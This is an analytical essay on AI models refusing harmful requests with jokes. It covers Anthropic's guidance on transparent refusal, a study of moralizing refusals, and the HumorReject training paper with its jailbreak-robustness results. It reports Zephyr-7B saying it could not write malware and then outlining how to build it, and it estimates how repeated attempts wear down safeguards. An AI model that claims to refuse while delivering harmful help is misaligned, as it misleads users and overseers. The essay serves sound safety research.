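Anthropic lets Claude decline without giving its reasons, but wants it to be open that it is declining. Claude's constitution calls this being a "transparent conscientious objector". By default, Claude should also be willing to tell users what it can't help with so that they can look for help elsewhere, whatever instructions it has from the operator (the company that built a product on it). For example, if an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather and a customer asks about it, Claude should say that it can't discuss the subject.

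None of these passages deals with jokes, but their implications for jokes are fairly clear. If the assistant answers the man who wants a doctor's note with only a joke about handwriting, he may not realize that he has to look elsewhere. Anthropic also considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to placate people or avoid controversy. A joke accompanied by a clear refusal avoids both problems.

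An operator can give Claude a different name and personality, so a company could presumably have it play a comedian. Claude would still have to tell users what it won't do in that role.

The joke may raise a question of honesty, because "My handwriting is far too legible" isn't true of a program that has no handwriting. Anthropic's honesty rules cover sincere assertions but exempt performative ones, such as role-play, which both sides know don't express the speaker's own view. A joke would presumably be exempt too, but only if the user recognizes it as a joke. If the user instead concludes that the system has a fault, the joke has created a false impression, which Anthropic wants Claude to avoid doing even by implication.

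Anthropic expects Claude to be more playful in casual conversation and more precise in technical discussion. This helps little with refusals, since a chatty user can ask for something serious. More useful advice is to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the reply that works best across all of them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 950 of 1,000 people who ask for a forged note want a long weekend, and the other 50 are too depressed to face work. Suppose also that a joke mildly amuses everyone in the first group and hurts everyone in the second. The joke does more harm than good if one person's hurt outweighs the amusement of 19 others. I think it probably does, which is a reason to save the joke for users who have shown they are in a light mood.

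Claude's behavior doesn't always look like the character Anthropic describes. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to moralize when nobody has asked for ethical guidance, yet Claude Opus 4.6 expressed disapproval in 82% of the refusals that Li and colleagues collected. This doesn't flatly contradict Anthropic's guidance, because the advice to decline without judging concerns requests that are almost always innocent, and most of the test requests were plainly harmful. Anthropic also concedes that training is difficult and that Claude may not always match its description.

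### Users in crisis

Models refused about 91% of requests concerning suicide or self-harm, with more empathy and more apologies than for any other group of harms. Even so, around 40% of these refusals told users that their request or intention was wrong. Li and colleagues worry that this deepens the shame many suicidal people already feel, and cite British clinical guidance that calls for a non-judgmental attitude. They still think the refusal has to be clear.

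A joke would avoid the moral judgment, but it would treat the request lightly when the person may never have told anyone before. An assistant can avoid both faults by being warm and serious: "I won't help you hurt yourself. I'm glad you told me. Are you safe right now?"

Anthropic says Claude should always refer the user to emergency services or give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, even if an operator has restricted what else it can discuss. A reply that only jokes does neither. Even a joke next to a helpline number could do harm, because a referral works only if the user acts on it. The same is true of a safety advertisement, and people who had thought about one such advertisement as funny were less inclined to act on it.

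Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects*, reports that some Claude models can end an abusive conversation, but only after repeated refusals and redirects have failed. They are not supposed to do so if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or someone else. The assistant may therefore have to keep talking to someone who is insulting it and is also in danger. A joke that would deflect another user's insult could sound to this person like one more sign that nobody takes them seriously.

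### Training a model to joke

In all the refusals discussed so far, a developer could add the joke or leave it out. In *HumorReject*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used the joke as the safeguard itself. They observed that safety training mostly teaches a model to open with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", and that much of the model's safety then depends on those first few words. They wanted a model that would stay safe without them, and chose humor because a joke can withhold harmful content without stating a refusal.

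They trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on 400 examples, each pairing a request with a better and a worse reply. For 200 harmful requests, the better reply was a joke by GPT-4o and the worse one was a harmful answer from a model with few safeguards. For 200 harmless requests, the better reply was an ordinary answer and the worse one was a joke, so the models could also learn when not to joke.

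Wu and colleagues told GPT-4o to write jokes without any explicit refusal or negative tone, so almost every joke in the training set was meant to be a joke-only reply. One harmful request was for a podcast episode spreading false information about a deadly disease. The preferred reply proposed an episode on "Spontaneous Chicken Dance Syndrome", whose victims start dancing when they hear the word "broccoli".

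They then gave the Llama model 100 harmful requests, before and after training.

| Type of reply | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Humorous | 0% | 95% |
| Explicit refusal | 96% | 2% |
| Safe | 97% | 100% |

The first two rows show that the training worked as intended. The third shows little, because a difference of three replies could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues' definition of "safe" matters more. They had another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge the replies, and told it to count a reply as safe if it gave no substantial help with the harmful request. A reply that only joked or changed the subject could therefore get full marks, provided it didn't encourage the harmful act or make it seem acceptable. The evaluation didn't include users reading and reacting to the jokes.

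The clearer gain came when the researchers tried to manipulate the models into helping. In one group of tests, an average of 63% of the Llama model's replies were safe before it was trained to joke, and 99% were safe after. In another group of tests on the same model, a different kind of safety training did better than joke training, scoring 89% against 84%.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the training with a plain refusal in place of each joke. Under strong manipulation, the model trained on jokes replied safely about 95% of the time, and the model trained on plain refusals less than 5% of the time. The researchers credit the humor for the difference. But the plain version used the same sentence, "I'm sorry, but I cannot fulfill that request", for all 200 harmful requests, while GPT-4o wrote a separate joke for each. The difference could come as much from the variety of the replies, or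 from the missing refusal phrase, as from the humor. The experiment doesn't include a model trained to change the subject in 200 different serious ways, which might do just as well.

Training the Llama model to joke did not seem to make it less useful for ordinary requests. It answered 60.8% of a set of exam questions correctly after training, up from 58.0%. In a test for needless refusals, it complied with 237 of 250 harmless requests, one fewer than before.

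### Humor by training and humor by instruction

A developer can get jokes with far less work by asking for them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Wu and colleagues say that early versions of xAI's Grok got their humor this way, and they blame the method for Grok's poor showing in a 2023 safety comparison. That is only one possible explanation, since Grok surely differed from its rivals in other ways.

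To test the idea, the researchers instructed several models to turn harmful requests into absurd jokes and never to refuse directly. Two small models followed the instruction poorly, but the more capable Qwen2.5-72B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it much better. However, someone running an open model can leave the instruction out, which removes its protection.

Wu and colleagues therefore make a good case for training as a way to keep a model safe under manipulation. But an instruction to joke has advantages they don't discuss for an assistant that talks to the public. If the model already refuses reliably, the instruction changes only the tone, and a developer who removes it gets plain refusals back. The developer can also require a clear no with every joke. The instructed chatbot that called a writer "plot architect" also said that it couldn't build the outline.

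In a model trained like Wu and colleagues' model, the joke and the safeguard are the same thing, so a hospital that wanted a serious model couldn't remove the jokes without risking the protection. Asking for a serious tone wouldn't be enough either. When Wu and colleagues requested a formal style, the model kept joking in the formal part of its answer.

This matters most for users in crisis. In the training set, the better reply to every harmful request was a joke, so the models had no examples of a harmful request where a serious reply was the right one. Wu and colleagues tried to keep out jokes that trivialize serious concerns. But under their definition of safety, if someone asked for a way to kill themselves and the model answered with a story about dancing squirrels, the reply would count as safe as long as it didn't help them do it or make suicide seem acceptable.

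### A boundary that the user never learns about

Whether an assistant withholds something and whether it tells the user so are separate matters, and all four combinations are possible.

| | With a clear no | Without a clear no |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant withholds the note | "I won't write a forged doctor's note. My handwriting is far too legible anyway." | "My handwriting is far too legible for a doctor's note." |
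| The assistant supplies the note | "I can't help with forgery, but a typical note would read as follows", and then the note | The note |

Wu and colleagues counted explicit refusals separately from safety, so a model could score as safe without explicitly refusing. After their training, the Llama model's explicit refusals almost disappeared, but its safety score hardly changed.

An assistant can also state a boundary clearly and then cross it, which is the real risk in the bottom left corner. Li and colleagues quote an older model, Zephyr-7B, which was asked for malicious software. It said it couldn't write code, then began to outline how a developer would make the program. They deliberately judge whether a model has complied by what it delivers, because that often differs from what it says it will do.

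A joke-only reply has the opposite weakness. When the researchers tried to manipulate their Llama model into explaining how to build a bomb, it once returned five steps for making a sandwich. The reply was harmless, but nothing in it showed that the model had declined, so a user could reasonably take it for a bug and try again. The chicken-dance podcast has the same problem, since a user could respond, "funny, but make it believable".

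The trained model also failed to comply with 13 of the 250 harmless requests. If it answered any of those with a joke, a user who was entitled to an answer would have got nonsense instead, with no hint that rewording the request might help. A plain refusal is annoying too, but the user can argue with it.

A joke is not much better than an explicit refusal at hiding the boundary from a person who means harm. Hiding it has some value, because he can adjust his wording once he knows it didn't work, but a recipe full of rubber chickens makes that nearly as clear.

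What the user believes can also affect safety, because every further attempt is another chance for the assistant to slip. Take an invented case in which a joking model gives way on 1% of attempts and a plainly refusing one on 2%. Users who get a clear no try twice in all, while users who get jokes try six times, either because they missed the refusal or because it sounded negotiable. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a user gets what he wants is:

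- clear no: 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4.0%
- joke only: 1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9%

The joking model is twice as reliable per reply but does worse per user when each user makes six attempts. With three attempts, its per-user figure would be 3.0%, and it would do better than the other model. Wu and colleagues measured only the reliability of single replies, so the actual number of attempts is unknown.

A developer might be able to keep the robustness and still tell the user that the model is refusing. The model could open with the joke and end with "I won't help with this", so that its safety would not depend on the opening words. The app could also display a notice whenever a separate check finds that the model has avoided a harmful request. Wu and colleagues tested neither approach, and training a model to write refusal phrases again might bring back some of the weakness they set out to remove.
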